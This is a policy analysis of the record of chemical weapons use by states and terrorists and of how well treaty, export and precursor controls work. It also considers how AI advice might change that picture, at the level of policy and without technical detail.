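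### Tear gas in Ukraine

Ukraine has documented more than 14,000 cases of Russian forces using chemical munitions, according to UNN's *Украина передала странам — участницам Конвенции результаты расследования применения рф химических боеприпасов* (2026). This count comes from one side in the war, and no outside body could check most of it. The OPCW has confirmed that samples from the front contained CS, a tear gas that armies may not use in combat. The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, but the OPCW has not confirmed this.

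In November 2026 Ukraine gave the other OPCW members a 79-page report blaming Russian troops for one attack in 2024. The OPCW found that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met OPCW standards, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026). This finding makes tampering less likely, but it does not cover who threw the grenades. Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, said the report rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. He also said Russia regularly gives the OPCW data on Ukrainian use of toxic chemicals, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия передает ОЗХО данные о применении ВСУ химикатов, рассказал постпред* (2026).

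Officials from 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop using chemicals as weapons, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia* (2026). Ukraine has also asked the OPCW to move from documenting the use of chemicals to identifying the people responsible (Ukrinform's *Україна закликала ОЗХЗ встановити відповідальних за застосування Росією хімічних речовин на фронті* (2026)). The OPCW would need a new mandate from its members to do this.

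Other states have penalized Russia for its conduct. After the Salisbury attack, more than 20 countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats, and the EU created a sanctions regime specifically for chemical weapons, which it later used over the poisoning of Alexei Navalny. In 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council. None of these penalties led Russia to admit anything. Their effect is also hard to isolate because the sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine are far larger.

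### Accusations against other countries

The evidence against other governments is weaker or less independent. The OPCW has not confirmed the American accusations against Sudan and Iran. Malaysian authorities found that the nerve agent VX killed Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017. The United States and South Korea blamed North Korea, which denies responsibility and in any case never joined the Convention.

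### Why do most states comply?

The OPCW has found only one of its 193 member governments responsible for using chemical weapons. That count overstates the treaty's success, because most members have not fought a war since 1997 in which chemical weapons would have helped them, and inspectors could have missed a secret arsenal. The main thing to explain is why governments that had a use for these weapons and could make them so rarely turned to them.

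One explanation for states' restraint is that they regard chemical weapons as unacceptable. The political scientist Richard Price argued this in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He pointed out that governments agreed in 1899 not to use shells that spread asphyxiating gas, before such shells had been proven in war, so a judgement that they did not work can hardly explain the ban. Armies broke that ban on a huge scale in the First World War, yet the idea that gas was different from other weapons survived. In the Second World War, the main armies in Europe held large stocks of chemical weapons but did not use them against each other on the battlefield.

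The rival answer is that chemical weapons are not much use to a modern army. Wind and weather make them unreliable, and trained soldiers with masks and suits can survive them. They also slow down the side that uses them, because its own troops must wear the same gear. An army with good artillery and aircraft can usually do more damage with explosives. On this view, governments gave up something they did not much want, and fear of retaliation explains the rest of their restraint.

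The choice of victims supports the second view. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Iraq used it against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s, both largely against people with little protection. Assad's victims were mostly civilians and lightly equipped rebels. *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019) describes his attacks as part of a strategy of "punitive counterinsurgency", in which the army punished the population of rebel areas. The weapons were useful for that purpose. Russia's alleged poisonings also fit this view, because wind and enemy gas masks are not obstacles for an assassin.

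But the limited military value of chemical weapons does not explain why violators lie about using them. No government today claims a right to use these weapons. Assad denied his attacks, and Russia answers each accusation with a denial or a counter-accusation. They evidently think that admitting use would hurt them, including with friendly governments that would otherwise back them. Limited military value also does not explain why armies held back in the many civil wars since 1997 in which they faced unprotected opponents and could get chlorine.

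Both explanations are probably partly right, and they reinforce each other. A taboo is easier to keep when armies have little use for the weapon, and an army that has not trained with a weapon for decades will find it less useful. The war in Ukraine fits either explanation. Russia has the expertise to make far worse chemical weapons than tear gas, but there is no confirmed case of it using nerve agents on the battlefield. That could be because of the political cost, or because nerve agents would not have won it much ground.

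How far the ban can be relied on depends on how much of states' restraint comes from a taboo and how much from the weapons' low military value. A taboo should hold even if the weapons become more useful. If states hold back mainly because the weapons have little military value, new technology could undo that restraint, for example by making the weapons more accurate or harder to trace.

### What AI changes for a government

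Assad's chemists knew how to make sarin years before chatbots could answer chemistry questions, and Russia inherited the largest chemical weapons programme in the world. Both states already had the knowledge they needed, so AI advice would have given them little uplift. To the extent that anything restrained them, it was the political and military consequences they expected, and AI does not obviously make other governments less angry when they discover a violation.

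AI is still a concern because it could make a programme quicker, or small enough to hide. A secret programme looks worthwhile to a government if B > K + pC, where B is the benefit it expects, K is the cost of the programme, p is the chance that others discover it, and C is the penalty if they do.

In an invented example, the benefit B is 40, the programme's cost K is 10, the penalty C is 100 and the chance of discovery p is one half. The expected cost is 60, so the government holds back. If AI halves the programme's cost, the total falls only to 55, and the government still holds back. But if AI also reduces the people and buildings needed, and the chance of discovery drops to 0.3, the total falls to 35 and the programme looks worthwhile. When the penalty is large compared with the programme's cost, making the programme easier to hide matters more than making it cheaper.

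A programme with fewer people may be easier to hide, because specialists can defect or talk. The OPCW's recent progress in Syria owes a lot to interviews with the old programme's experts and to the paperwork it left behind. Syria's ambassador to the UN says his government has handed over more than 60,000 pages. A programme that used software in place of some chemists would have fewer potential witnesses, although it might leave digital records instead.

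Syria's Assad government hid chemical weapons from inspectors for more than ten years without help from AI. If a government already under international scrutiny could do that, the chance of finding a secret stockpile was low to begin with, and AI can only lower it so far. Assad was exposed by using the weapons, which left casualties and chemical traces in the soil. AI does not make an attack on a town less visible, though it might make it easier to obscure who was responsible.

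AI would probably make the most difference to a government that wants chemical weapons but lacks the experts to make them. Quite a few countries may lack that expertise, since 113 of the Convention's 193 members have declared no industrial facilities to the OPCW. But a country with little chemical industry would also have to buy equipment and materials abroad, and foreign suppliers and intelligence services might notice. A government that only wanted to kill one dissident would need far less of everything and might go unnoticed.

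## What has stopped or limited chemical attacks by terrorists and individuals?

Most terrorists never attempt a chemical attack, and most of those who do cause little harm. *Chemical Terrorism* (National Academies, 2024) cites a count of 292 chemical attacks worldwide between 1970 and 2015. The database behind that count lists more than 150,000 terrorist attacks of all kinds for those years, so roughly one in 500 involved a chemical. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and Islamic State got much further than other groups. The Chemical Weapons Convention stopped neither of them, although a law of the kind it now requires might have helped in Japan.

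### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a cult that mixed Buddhist and Hindu ideas with a belief that the world would soon end. By the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, assets worth many millions of dollars and trained scientists among its senior members. It was trying to make both biological and chemical weapons. On 27 June 1994 it released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, a city of about 300,000 people. Eight people died, one of them years later. On 20 March 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo subway.

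*Aum Shinrikyo*, a Council on Foreign Relations profile, cites US government figures of 12 deaths in the Tokyo attack and an estimated 6,000 people who sought medical care. Later counts give 13 or 14 deaths, partly because some victims died long afterwards. The National Academies put the number of people with serious poisoning at 54, with more than a thousand others who had mild symptoms, so many of the people who went to hospital were probably frightened rather than badly hurt. The attack was still terrible, but it fell far short of the cult's aim of bringing down the Japanese state.

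*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) gives the fullest account of the cult's weapons programmes. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and his team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of them in prison. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reprinted the study's main observations. The biological programme failed, but the chemical programme was more capable than the Tokyo attack suggested, so the death toll is a poor measure of what the cult could make.

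The cult's own organisation did much to hold it back. The leaders did most of the key work themselves, which protected the secret but shut out members with useful skills. An AI adviser might ease that trade-off, since asking it a question does not let another person in on the plot. The cult's strict hierarchy helped the leaders start and fund the programmes, but it also left decisions to people with poor judgement. The cult struggled throughout to spread the agents effectively. It also had repeated accidents, but neither these nor internal dissent deterred the leaders, who persuaded, isolated or killed members who objected.

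Comparing the two programmes at the study's launch, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes a practical feel for the work, whereas a properly trained person can make a chemical agent by following a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). If he is right, the need for tacit knowledge is less of a barrier to making chemical weapons than biological ones, and written advice from an AI could take an attacker further. But he was talking about people who were already trained, and a recipe does not solve the problem of delivery.

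### What the Japanese police could do

Before the subway attack, the Japanese police had evidence that Aum was producing chemical weapons, but they could not prosecute anyone for it because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas. Japan had signed the Convention in 1993 but had not yet passed a matching criminal law, and the treaty did not enter into force until 1997.

The police had other grounds to act, because members of the cult had committed kidnappings and murders. Officers finally raided its premises two days after the subway attack, as part of a kidnapping investigation. Yuki and colleagues call the earlier police pursuit remarkably lax, but they also found that even occasional raids, or just the expectation of one, badly disrupted the weapons work. A group that fears a search has to hide or destroy what it has made, so it loses time and material even if the police never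 arrive.

Japan's parliament outlawed the manufacture and possession of sarin within weeks of the attack, and the country ratified the Convention that September. The case is probably the best evidence that the Convention's requirement for national criminal laws can protect people from terrorists. Had the law existed before the attack, the police could have acted on what they already knew. It is less certain that they would have, because they had been slow to pursue kidnapping and murder, which were already crimes.

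### Islamic State

Islamic State could make chemical weapons in the territory it ruled without hiding from the police. When it took Mosul, Iraq's second city, in June 2014, it gained control of the city's university, including laboratories, specialised equipment and stores of chemicals. Scientists working for the group used them to produce weapons, according to *ISIL (Da’esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq*, a summary by UNITAD, the UN team that investigated the group's crimes there. Controls on the sale of chemicals do little against a group that has seized existing stocks. Iraq was a party to the Convention throughout, but its government could not enforce the treaty in a city it no longer controlled.

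Even with these advantages, the group turned only two toxic substances into working weapons, though it developed at least eight and tested some of them on prisoners. Its best-documented attack hit Taza Khurmatu, a small Shia Turkmen town south of Kirkuk, on 8 March 2016. At least 27 of the rockets fired at the town carried sulfur mustard, a blistering agent on Schedule 1. Two children died, and thousands of residents sought treatment.

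Estimates of how often ISIL used chemical weapons vary. UNITAD lists the attack on Taza Khurmatu and says there may have been at least 12 more in Iraq between 2014 and 2017. UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use* reports at least 13, without that caveat. Hart's *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Iraq* says the defence analysts Jane's IHS had counted at least 19 uses by November 2016. A global database that the National Academies used lists 31. In Syria, GPPi attributed roughly seven attacks to the group. These counts differ in area, period and standard of proof, so they do not necessarily contradict one another.

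A UN team has identified more than 3,000 victims of Islamic State's chemical attacks, according to the American Society of International Law. In the well-documented cases, few victims died. By comparison, the group killed around 300 people with one truck bomb in Baghdad's Karrada district in July 2016, and shot well over a thousand captured cadets near Tikrit in 2014. Toxic agents thin out in the open air, and people who can leave the area and reach a doctor often survive. The group's chemical weapons were also improvised, and probably performed worse than an army's would have.

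The group's top leaders authorised chemical attacks and paid fighters bonuses for carrying them out, which suggests that they valued something other than the number of dead, most likely the fear the attacks caused. People may flee a town after seeing others burned by mustard agent, even if almost everyone survives.

The Islamic State's chemical weapons programme ended because the group lost its territory, after Iraqi forces and their allies retook Mosul in 2017. Ordinary security work also mattered, and Iraqi authorities may have stopped four attempts to use chemical weapons in Baghdad in the summer of 2016. UNITAD, the UN team that investigated the group's crimes, gave Iraq's judiciary a confidential report on the programme in October 2023, but UN News notes that prosecutions are rare.

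### How often plots get anywhere

Generalizing from two famous cases could easily mislead. *Pick Your POICN*, the article that introduced the main database of plots and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, criticizes most research on unconventional terrorism for relying on theory or a handful of prominent cases. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, gives the newest totals from the database, which is kept at the University of Maryland. It lists 593 events from 1990 to 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. About 77% of the events and 84% of the attacks involved a chemical.

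How often plotters reached an attack depended heavily on who they were. These are the categories with more than 20 events:

| Motive | Events | Attacks or attempts | Share reaching an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamist | 199 | 70 | 35% |
| Ethnonationalist | 126 | 56 | 44% |
| Cult | 44 | 27 | 61% |
| Criminal, possibly ideological | 43 | 12 | 28% |
| Left-wing | 41 | 28 | 68% |
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 22 | 100% |
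| Right-wing | 22 | 2 | 9% |

The motive is unknown in another 60 events. The anti-abortion activists' perfect record is less alarming than it looks, because most of their attacks appear to have used foul-smelling irritants, which take little skill to use. Reporting also distorts the figures, because an abandoned plan to foul a clinic is unlikely to be reported.

Most chemical attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Of about 400 chemical plots that the National Academies examined for 1990 to 2020, around half ended in use, and researchers could confirm a death in only about 12% of those uses. That is about 24 plots, or one in 17 of the total. Binder has a higher figure for attacks of every kind, with 65 of 284 (23%) fatal. Fewer than a dozen perpetrators caused most of the casualties.

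Attackers have mostly used ordinary substances. At least 90 of the roughly 200 chemical uses involved toxic industrial chemicals, which are poisonous substances that companies make and trade in bulk. Three military agents, sarin, sulfur mustard and VX, appear in 49 plots and 19 uses, and Aum and Islamic State probably account for many of those uses. On average, attacks with industrial chemicals have been less lethal than attacks with nerve agents. Terrorists have seldom managed to use the substances that the Convention restricts most tightly, though it is hard to say how much of that is due to the restrictions and how much to the difficulty of making them. Controls on the ingredients are part of the reason, along with the cost and danger of the work.

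### Why most terrorists choose something else

The most common obstacle may be lack of interest. Guns and bombs work, terrorists know how to get them, and a group in a hurry has little reason to spend months on a weapon that may fail. The National Academies list other deterrents, including the danger to the people handling the chemicals, fear of reprisal for using a banned weapon, and the risk that an attack would disgust supporters.

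The international taboo could deter terrorists through fear of reprisal and of the disgust an attack would provoke, but the evidence that it does is mixed. Many nationalist groups with supporters to lose have pursued chemical weapons anyway, and the committee found no sign that having such supporters is enough to dissuade a group. A cult that expects the apocalypse has even less reason to care what outsiders think.

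A plotter who gives up on chemicals may also turn to something worse. Binder found 32 chemical plots that the plotters themselves dropped, and in 12 of them a conventional plot followed. In 2017, an Islamic State cell in Sydney dropped a chemical plan, tried and failed to put a bomb on an airliner, and went back to chemicals before the police stopped it. Binder raises the possibility that a government might prefer to leave a hopeless chemical plot alone for a while rather than push the plotters towards a bomb that would work. The logic is sound, since fewer chemical attacks do not always mean fewer deaths, but the policy would be nerve-racking to run.

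The Sydney cell is also the closest of the older cases to a plot assisted by a chatbot, because a controller in Syria directed it remotely. Even with this guidance, the men had not carried out a chemical attack by the time they were arrested.

### How plots come to light

The published datasets contain much more information about what plotters wanted than about how they were caught. Binder relies entirely on public sources, and police rarely publish the details of how a case began. In his data, the rises and falls in the number of foiled or abandoned plots appear to follow periods of tougher enforcement, which suggests that policing matters. In the Sydney case, a foreign intelligence service alerted the Australian police to the cell. OPCW inspectors have no part in this police and intelligence work, and the Convention helps only through the national criminal laws it requires.

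Insurgents are much harder to police. At least 122 of the 284 attacks (43%) took place in or near an active insurgency, in countries such as Iraq, Afghanistan and Sri Lanka. Every attack recorded since 2021 was in Ukraine or Russia. Insurgents often have more money and a safer place to work than terrorist cells. Binder thinks their use of chemical weapons has become more sophisticated over the past 40 years, and warns that researchers have neglected it by grouping it with terrorism.

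### Killers without a cause

Binder's separate database of perpetrators includes 12 individuals whose plots each killed five or more people, 203 in total. All 12 had criminal rather than political motives, such as a grudge or money, and only one is known to have had an advanced education.

This weakens the idea that lack of skill keeps individuals from killing. The National Academies report that better-educated perpetrators were more likely to succeed and injured more people, but the data they used record education for only 84 of 398 people. Journalists are also more likely to mention a degree in chemistry than the lack of one. Someone can probably murder several people with very little knowledge, while an attack on the scale of Tokyo takes a good deal. AI advice would therefore add least to the smaller crimes, which untrained people can already commit.

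Many criminal cases involve insiders, who have lawful access to a dangerous chemical or know someone who does. Laws against misuse still apply to them, but checks on whether a buyer has a legitimate job are likely to let them through.

### Recent arrests and the role of chatbots

In November 2025, counter-terrorism police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor and two other men, and accused the doctor of preparing ricin, a plant toxin on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the accusation is true, the person preparing the toxin already had much of the scientific education that people worry an AI system might replace.

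Chatbots feature in a growing number of other cases. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, identifies at least eleven terrorist or extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. In late August 2026, for example, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that AI played a part in the planning. The paper also describes interviews in which militants of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, said they used chatbots "a lot", including to make their explosives more powerful.

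In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. In a complaint against an alleged accomplice, federal investigators said the bomber had asked an AI chat program about explosives. The alleged accomplice died in custody soon afterwards, so no jury heard the evidence.

Violent people clearly ask chatbots for help now, but it is much harder to tell whether the answers make them more capable. Prosecutors only need to prove what a suspect did and intended, so they have no reason to show that the suspect could not have learned the same thing from a search engine. The interest in explosives fits the older pattern of attackers mostly staying with weapons they already know.

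### Does past failure predict future failure?

*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes how several senior public figures and political scientists expected terrorists to cause mass casualties with a weapon of mass destruction within five or ten years. Nearly a quarter of a century after Aum's attacks, nothing close to the scale they feared had happened. Anyone who now expects AI to bring a wave of chemical attacks should explain why this forecast is more reliable than the earlier ones.

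But the record contains too few attacks to support much confidence in the opposite conclusion. If Tokyo is the only chemical attack since 1990 in which terrorists killed ten or more strangers in a country at peace, there has been one such attack in 35 years. Assuming these attacks happen independently and at a steady rate, that is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate as high as one every six years or as low as one every 1,400 years. The assumption of a steady rate is itself in dispute.

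The number of plots is also uncertain. Some foiled plots never become public, and Binder suspects that an unknown number of successful bombers and gunmen looked into chemicals first and gave up. If there are many such people, the true failure rate is higher than the database implies, but more people are also interested in these weapons than anyone has counted. Some of them might not give up if the work became easier.

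Recent data cannot yet show whether chatbots have led to more chemical attacks. The data from Binder's team, which end in June 2024, include no more than ten events in any year after 2017, so there was no obvious surge after chatbots came into wide use in late 2022. But the chatbots of that period were far weaker than today's, and the numbers are so small that a real increase could go unnoticed. If five events a year were normal, a year with ten or more would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so even if the rate doubled, a single year with ten events would only just stand out.

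Some of the reasons past attackers failed are more likely to last than others. Police pressure will keep disrupting plots as long as governments maintain it. The preference for guns and bombs also looks likely to last, but it depends partly on how difficult terrorists believe chemical weapons are to get and use. According to the National Academies, terrorists who choose chemical weapons over other unconventional weapons do so mainly because they think chemical weapons are easier to get and use. A chatbot that made a chemical attack sound simple could therefore tempt more people to try one, even if its advice was bad.

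Yuki and colleagues warn against taking any comfort from terrorists' failures. Aum failed repeatedly and wasted money on bizarre ideas before it succeeded. Its failures gave the police a chance to catch the group, but for a long time they did not take it.

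## How well do controls on precursors and toxic chemicals work?

Someone who knows how to make a chemical weapon still has to get the ingredients, and most people would have to buy them. Governments try to control these sales at several points between the factory and the customer. There is a fair amount of evidence about individual cases, but much less about how many attacks the controls have prevented.

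### From the treaty to the seller

The Convention's own limits on trade are strict, but they apply to few transactions. Parties may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to other parties and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and both governments must notify the OPCW in advance. They may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty. They may export Schedule 3 chemicals to those countries only if the recipient's government certifies a permitted use. Only four UN members are still outside the treaty, so the limits on Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals now affect very little of the world's trade. When parties trade these chemicals with each other, their governments mostly just have to declare the shipments.

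Export licensing is therefore the more important control. An exporter tells its government what it wants to sell, how much, to whom and for what use, and officials compare this with what their intelligence services know about the buyer. They can then refuse the licence or attach conditions. Resolution 1540 obliges every UN member to have export controls of some kind, but the most influential rules come from the Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries.

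The Australia Group was formed in response to the Iran-Iraq War. UN investigators confirmed in 1984 that chemical weapons had been used against Iranian troops, and it emerged that Iraq had bought much of what it needed to make them through ordinary trade with Western companies. Australia proposed that exporting countries align their export rules so that a buyer refused in one country could not go to another. The Group began with 15 members in 1985 and now has 42 countries plus the EU, according to the Australia Group (2025). India, the newest member, joined in 2018.

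Australia Group members agree on common lists of chemicals, equipment and biological materials that need an export licence. They also consult one another before approving a sale that another member has refused. Under the Group's guidelines, even an unlisted item needs a licence if the exporter knows, or the government warns, that the buyer may want it for a weapon. This "catch-all" rule is roughly the trade equivalent of the treaty's general purpose criterion, which defines chemical weapons by their intended use rather than by a list.

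The Australia Group has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone. In its June 2026 statement, it stressed that members keep full control of licensing and enforcement and judge the risks for themselves (Australia Group, 2026). Neither China nor Russia belongs, although many non-members use the Group's common lists in their own laws. Albania and Montenegro formally adopted its rules in 2025, the first countries to do so since Kazakhstan ten years earlier. Some developing countries have long objected that a club of exporters should not restrict trade between parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which promises them access to chemistry for peaceful purposes.

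Agreed changes also take time to become law. In September 2026 the European Commission updated the EU's list of goods that need an export licence, partly to match the Australia Group's 2025 decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, 2026). The regulation behind that list covers exports, transit and brokering, and the Commission is also evaluating all of it (European Commission, *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*).

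Customs officers then check whether the goods match the paperwork. They can open only a small share of shipments, so they depend on risk analysis and accurate descriptions. Since 2017, the international customs code has given many of the most traded scheduled chemicals their own numbers, which makes shipments of them easier to identify. But the trade declarations that governments submit to the OPCW still don't match for a large share of reported shipments.

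The seller is the last check on a purchase, and often the only one if the purchase is small and domestic. A supplier who knows the trade can tell when an order makes no sense for the customer's business. The question of who the customer is also arises with cloud laboratories, which are automated and take orders over the internet.

### Where controls failed, and where they worked

The most damaging known failure was Iraq's purchase of chemicals for weapons in the 1980s. Exporting governments had few rules for these chemicals, and they formed the Australia Group in response. Only in 2005 did a Dutch court convict the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government an ingredient that it used to make mustard gas. The court sentenced him to 15 years in prison, and an appeal court increased the sentence.

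Syria also bought chemicals abroad. In 2014 the British foreign secretary, William Hague, told Parliament that British companies had exported chemicals to Syria in the 1980s that had probably been used to make nerve agents. The government had since made its licensing rules much stricter, but officials could still use bad judgement in applying them. In January 2012, when Syria was already sliding into civil war, British officials licensed new chemical exports to the country for a stated industrial use. They revoked the licences that summer, after the EU had widened its sanctions, and the chemicals were never shipped.

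In 2019 a court in Antwerp, Belgium, convicted three companies and two managers of sending chemicals to Syria between 2014 and 2016 without the licences that EU sanctions required. The companies said they had not known about the rule. Belgian customs had let the shipments through, but later discovered the violations and brought the prosecution itself. Nobody showed that the chemicals had ended up in weapons, so the case is better evidence of weak border checks than of a supply route to Syria's chemical weapons programme.

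All of these customers were in countries whose governments had chemical weapons programmes. Controls on small purchases have a different record, and the best-documented cases involve explosives. In February 2011 a supplier in North Carolina told the FBI about an order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas. A freight company had separately reported the same shipment to the local police. Investigators found that he was planning to build bombs, and a court sentenced him to life in prison. Aldawsari had studied chemical engineering, but this did not help him with a supplier who wanted to know why a private individual needed the product.

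Reports of chemical purchases help only if someone acts on them. Norwegian customs had given the Police Security Service a list of a Polish chemicals dealer's customers that included Anders Behring Breivik. The service had not followed this up by July 2011, when he killed 77 people with a bomb and guns. An official inquiry criticised the service, and Norway later adopted the EU's limits on selling ingredients for explosives.

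Cases like these cannot give a success rate, because failures that end in a trial or an inquiry become public, while a plotter who expects questions and gives up leaves no record. Counts of refused licences or suspicious orders would be of limited help, since a rise could mean that there were more plotters, that officials were more alert or that shopkeepers were more nervous. The strongest indirect evidence that the controls work is that terrorists have rarely managed to use the tightly restricted substances, though the controls are only part of the reason.

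### The American programme that lapsed

For 16 years the United States had one of the more ambitious domestic systems. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007 to protect sites holding dangerous chemicals. According to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), companies holding any of more than 300 listed chemicals above set amounts had to report them. Officials used these reports to identify high-risk sites, which then had to write a security plan meeting 18 standards. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years to check the plan.

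By 2023 about 3,200 American sites counted as high-risk, or 7% of the roughly 45,000 that made, used or stored hazardous chemicals. Concentrating on these sites was reasonable, given how much hazardous material American industry uses. The programme covered attacks on sites as well as theft, so only part of it controlled access to ingredients.

Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate (Axios, 2023). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, could no longer require companies to report their chemicals, carry out their security plans or admit inspectors (CISA, *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*). Kelly Murray, then the agency's head of chemical security, wrote that the country was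 without a regulatory programme of this kind for the first time in 15 years (Murray, in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*). Industry groups wanted the programme back, and 3E, a company that advises on chemical regulation, reported on an attempt to revive it through the annual defence bill.

The programme had still not returned by September 2026, and the voluntary help meant to replace it had shrunk. CISA had 214 people working on chemical security at the end of the 2024 financial year and 52 a year later. It stopped most on-site assessments, and companies told the auditors they no longer knew whom to call. The last finished assessment of risks to the industry dates from 2015. CISA drafted a new one in February 2025 but put it on hold while the administration reviewed the policy behind it.

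Officials and companies agreed that the worst loss was the screening of staff and visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist. CISA had screened about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on it. The screening cost about $500,000 a year for about eight years, or around $300,000 for each person found. That is cheap if even one of them meant harm, but being on the watchlist does not prove intent to cause harm. The screening would also miss an insider with a private grudge, and Binder's data suggest that killers without a political cause are a large part of the problem.

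GAO recommended that CISA offer companies a voluntary version of the check. The Department of Homeland Security refused, citing legal, privacy and staffing difficulties. Those difficulties are real, but companies cannot run the check themselves because they have no access to the watchlist.

The protection CFATS gave is now very hard to measure. CISA has not assessed the effects of losing the programme, and when GAO asked for its old inspection data, the agency no longer kept them in a form that auditors could use. Counting attacks would not settle the matter, because terrorist attacks with chemicals were already very rare in the United States while the programme ran. CISA officials said inspectors had found some security weaknesses serious enough to need fixing on the spot. Some companies have surely kept up their precautions since 2023, but the government does not routinely check.

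### Europe's rules on sales

Within the single market, the main European controls apply at the point of sale. European Union (2019), the regulation now in force, limits which ingredients for home-made explosives the public can buy, though governments may license some private purchases. Sellers must check that a professional buyer has a trade that needs the product. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious orders to the authorities within 24 hours. They must also report large losses and thefts. The European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019) explains that the aim is for the whole supply chain to make these reports, so wholesalers have the same duty as shops.

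The regulation replaced one from 2013. European lawmakers judged that the earlier regulation had helped but needed strengthening, which was a political judgement rather than a measurement of attacks prevented.

These rules are about bombs, but the EU has been considering whether to use the same approach more widely. In its internal security strategy, *ProtectEU* (2025), the European Commission promised to review the rules "to include high-risk chemicals". The review was under way in February 2026, according to the Commission's later plan against terrorism, *ProtectEU* (2026). In that plan the Commission also promised a new action plan on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats before the end of the year, with more training and exercises. It called these threats unlikely but very damaging if they occur.

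Extending sales controls from explosives to poisons is practical, because Britain already does it. Under its Poisons Act, members of the public need a licence to buy certain poisons and certain ingredients for explosives, and sellers must report suspicious transactions involving either.

The American approach is to secure the sites that hold dangerous chemicals, which does little to stop an outsider from ordering them. The European approach of checking customers addresses those orders but does little about employees with access to the chemicals, so a country would ideally do both. Site protection in the United States is currently voluntary, and the EU has not yet decided how far its sales rules should extend beyond explosives.

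### Why common chemicals are hard to control

Governments cannot ban every chemical that could be used in an attack, because industry needs many of them in bulk. American manufacturers use chemicals of some kind in making 96% of their goods, according to GAO. Drug control has the same difficulty. The European Parliament's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors* (2025) notes that chemicals used to make illegal drugs are also essential in medicines, batteries, water treatment, fertilisers and plastics. Controls on such chemicals can slow a buyer down and create a record of the purchase, but they cannot make the chemicals scarce.

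A dishonest buyer is also harder to spot when a chemical has many honest buyers. Suppose suppliers screen very well, flagging 90% of orders from plotters and only 1% of all other orders. For a specialised chemical with 1,000 orders a year, one of them from a plotter, they would flag about 11 orders, few enough for the police to investigate, and each would have roughly a one in 12 chance of being the plotter's. For a common chemical with a million orders a year, ten of them from plotters, the same screening would flag about 10,000 orders, and each would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of being from a plotter.

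These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. Screening works best on chemicals that few people have reason to buy, and licensing those chemicals also burdens industry least. For common chemicals, a flag is useful mainly when police can combine it with other information about the buyer. With thousands of false alarms, shopkeepers who never hear back about their reports will probably stop making them.

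### What a better-informed buyer changes

None of these controls depends on testing the buyer's knowledge. Licensing officers ask who will use the chemical and for what, and sellers look for evidence of a real business. An AI system that explains chemistry to a buyer still cannot give him a lawful reason to hold a restricted chemical. Checks that rely on paperwork may become less reliable if AI makes false documents more convincing, but checks against official registers should be less affected.

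Controls on materials also prevent more attacks as knowledge spreads. In the earlier invented example, four attempts in 1,000 would succeed without AI advice. Controls that halved the chance of obtaining materials would prevent two of them. If AI advice made success four times as likely, 16 attempts would succeed, and the same controls would prevent eight.

The obvious objection is that knowledge and access are not separate. A better-informed buyer might need less material, or might switch to something that is easier to get. If AI advice also doubled the chance of obtaining materials, the sum would look like this:

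| Successful attempts per 1,000 | No added controls | Controls that halve access |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 4 | 2 |
| Advice helps with knowledge only | 16 | 8 |
| Advice also doubles access | 32 | 16 |

In the last row, the controls still prevent half the attacks, but 16 remain. That is as many as there would be with no added controls if the advice had helped only with knowledge. Advice that weakened the controls would do even more harm. The Australia Group discussed AI at its 2026 meeting, but in its statement the group reported only that members noted the benefits and the risks.

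Illicit drug makers already switch chemicals to avoid controls. When the European Commission proposed new rules on drug ingredients, it said that criminal networks increasingly avoid existing controls by using "designer precursors", substances with almost no lawful use outside research. The Commission proposed faster controls in response. Two committees of the European Parliament backed the proposal by 85 votes to four in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). The draft would ban designer precursors, with safeguards for research, and require online marketplaces to check that sellers are authorised before their listings go live.

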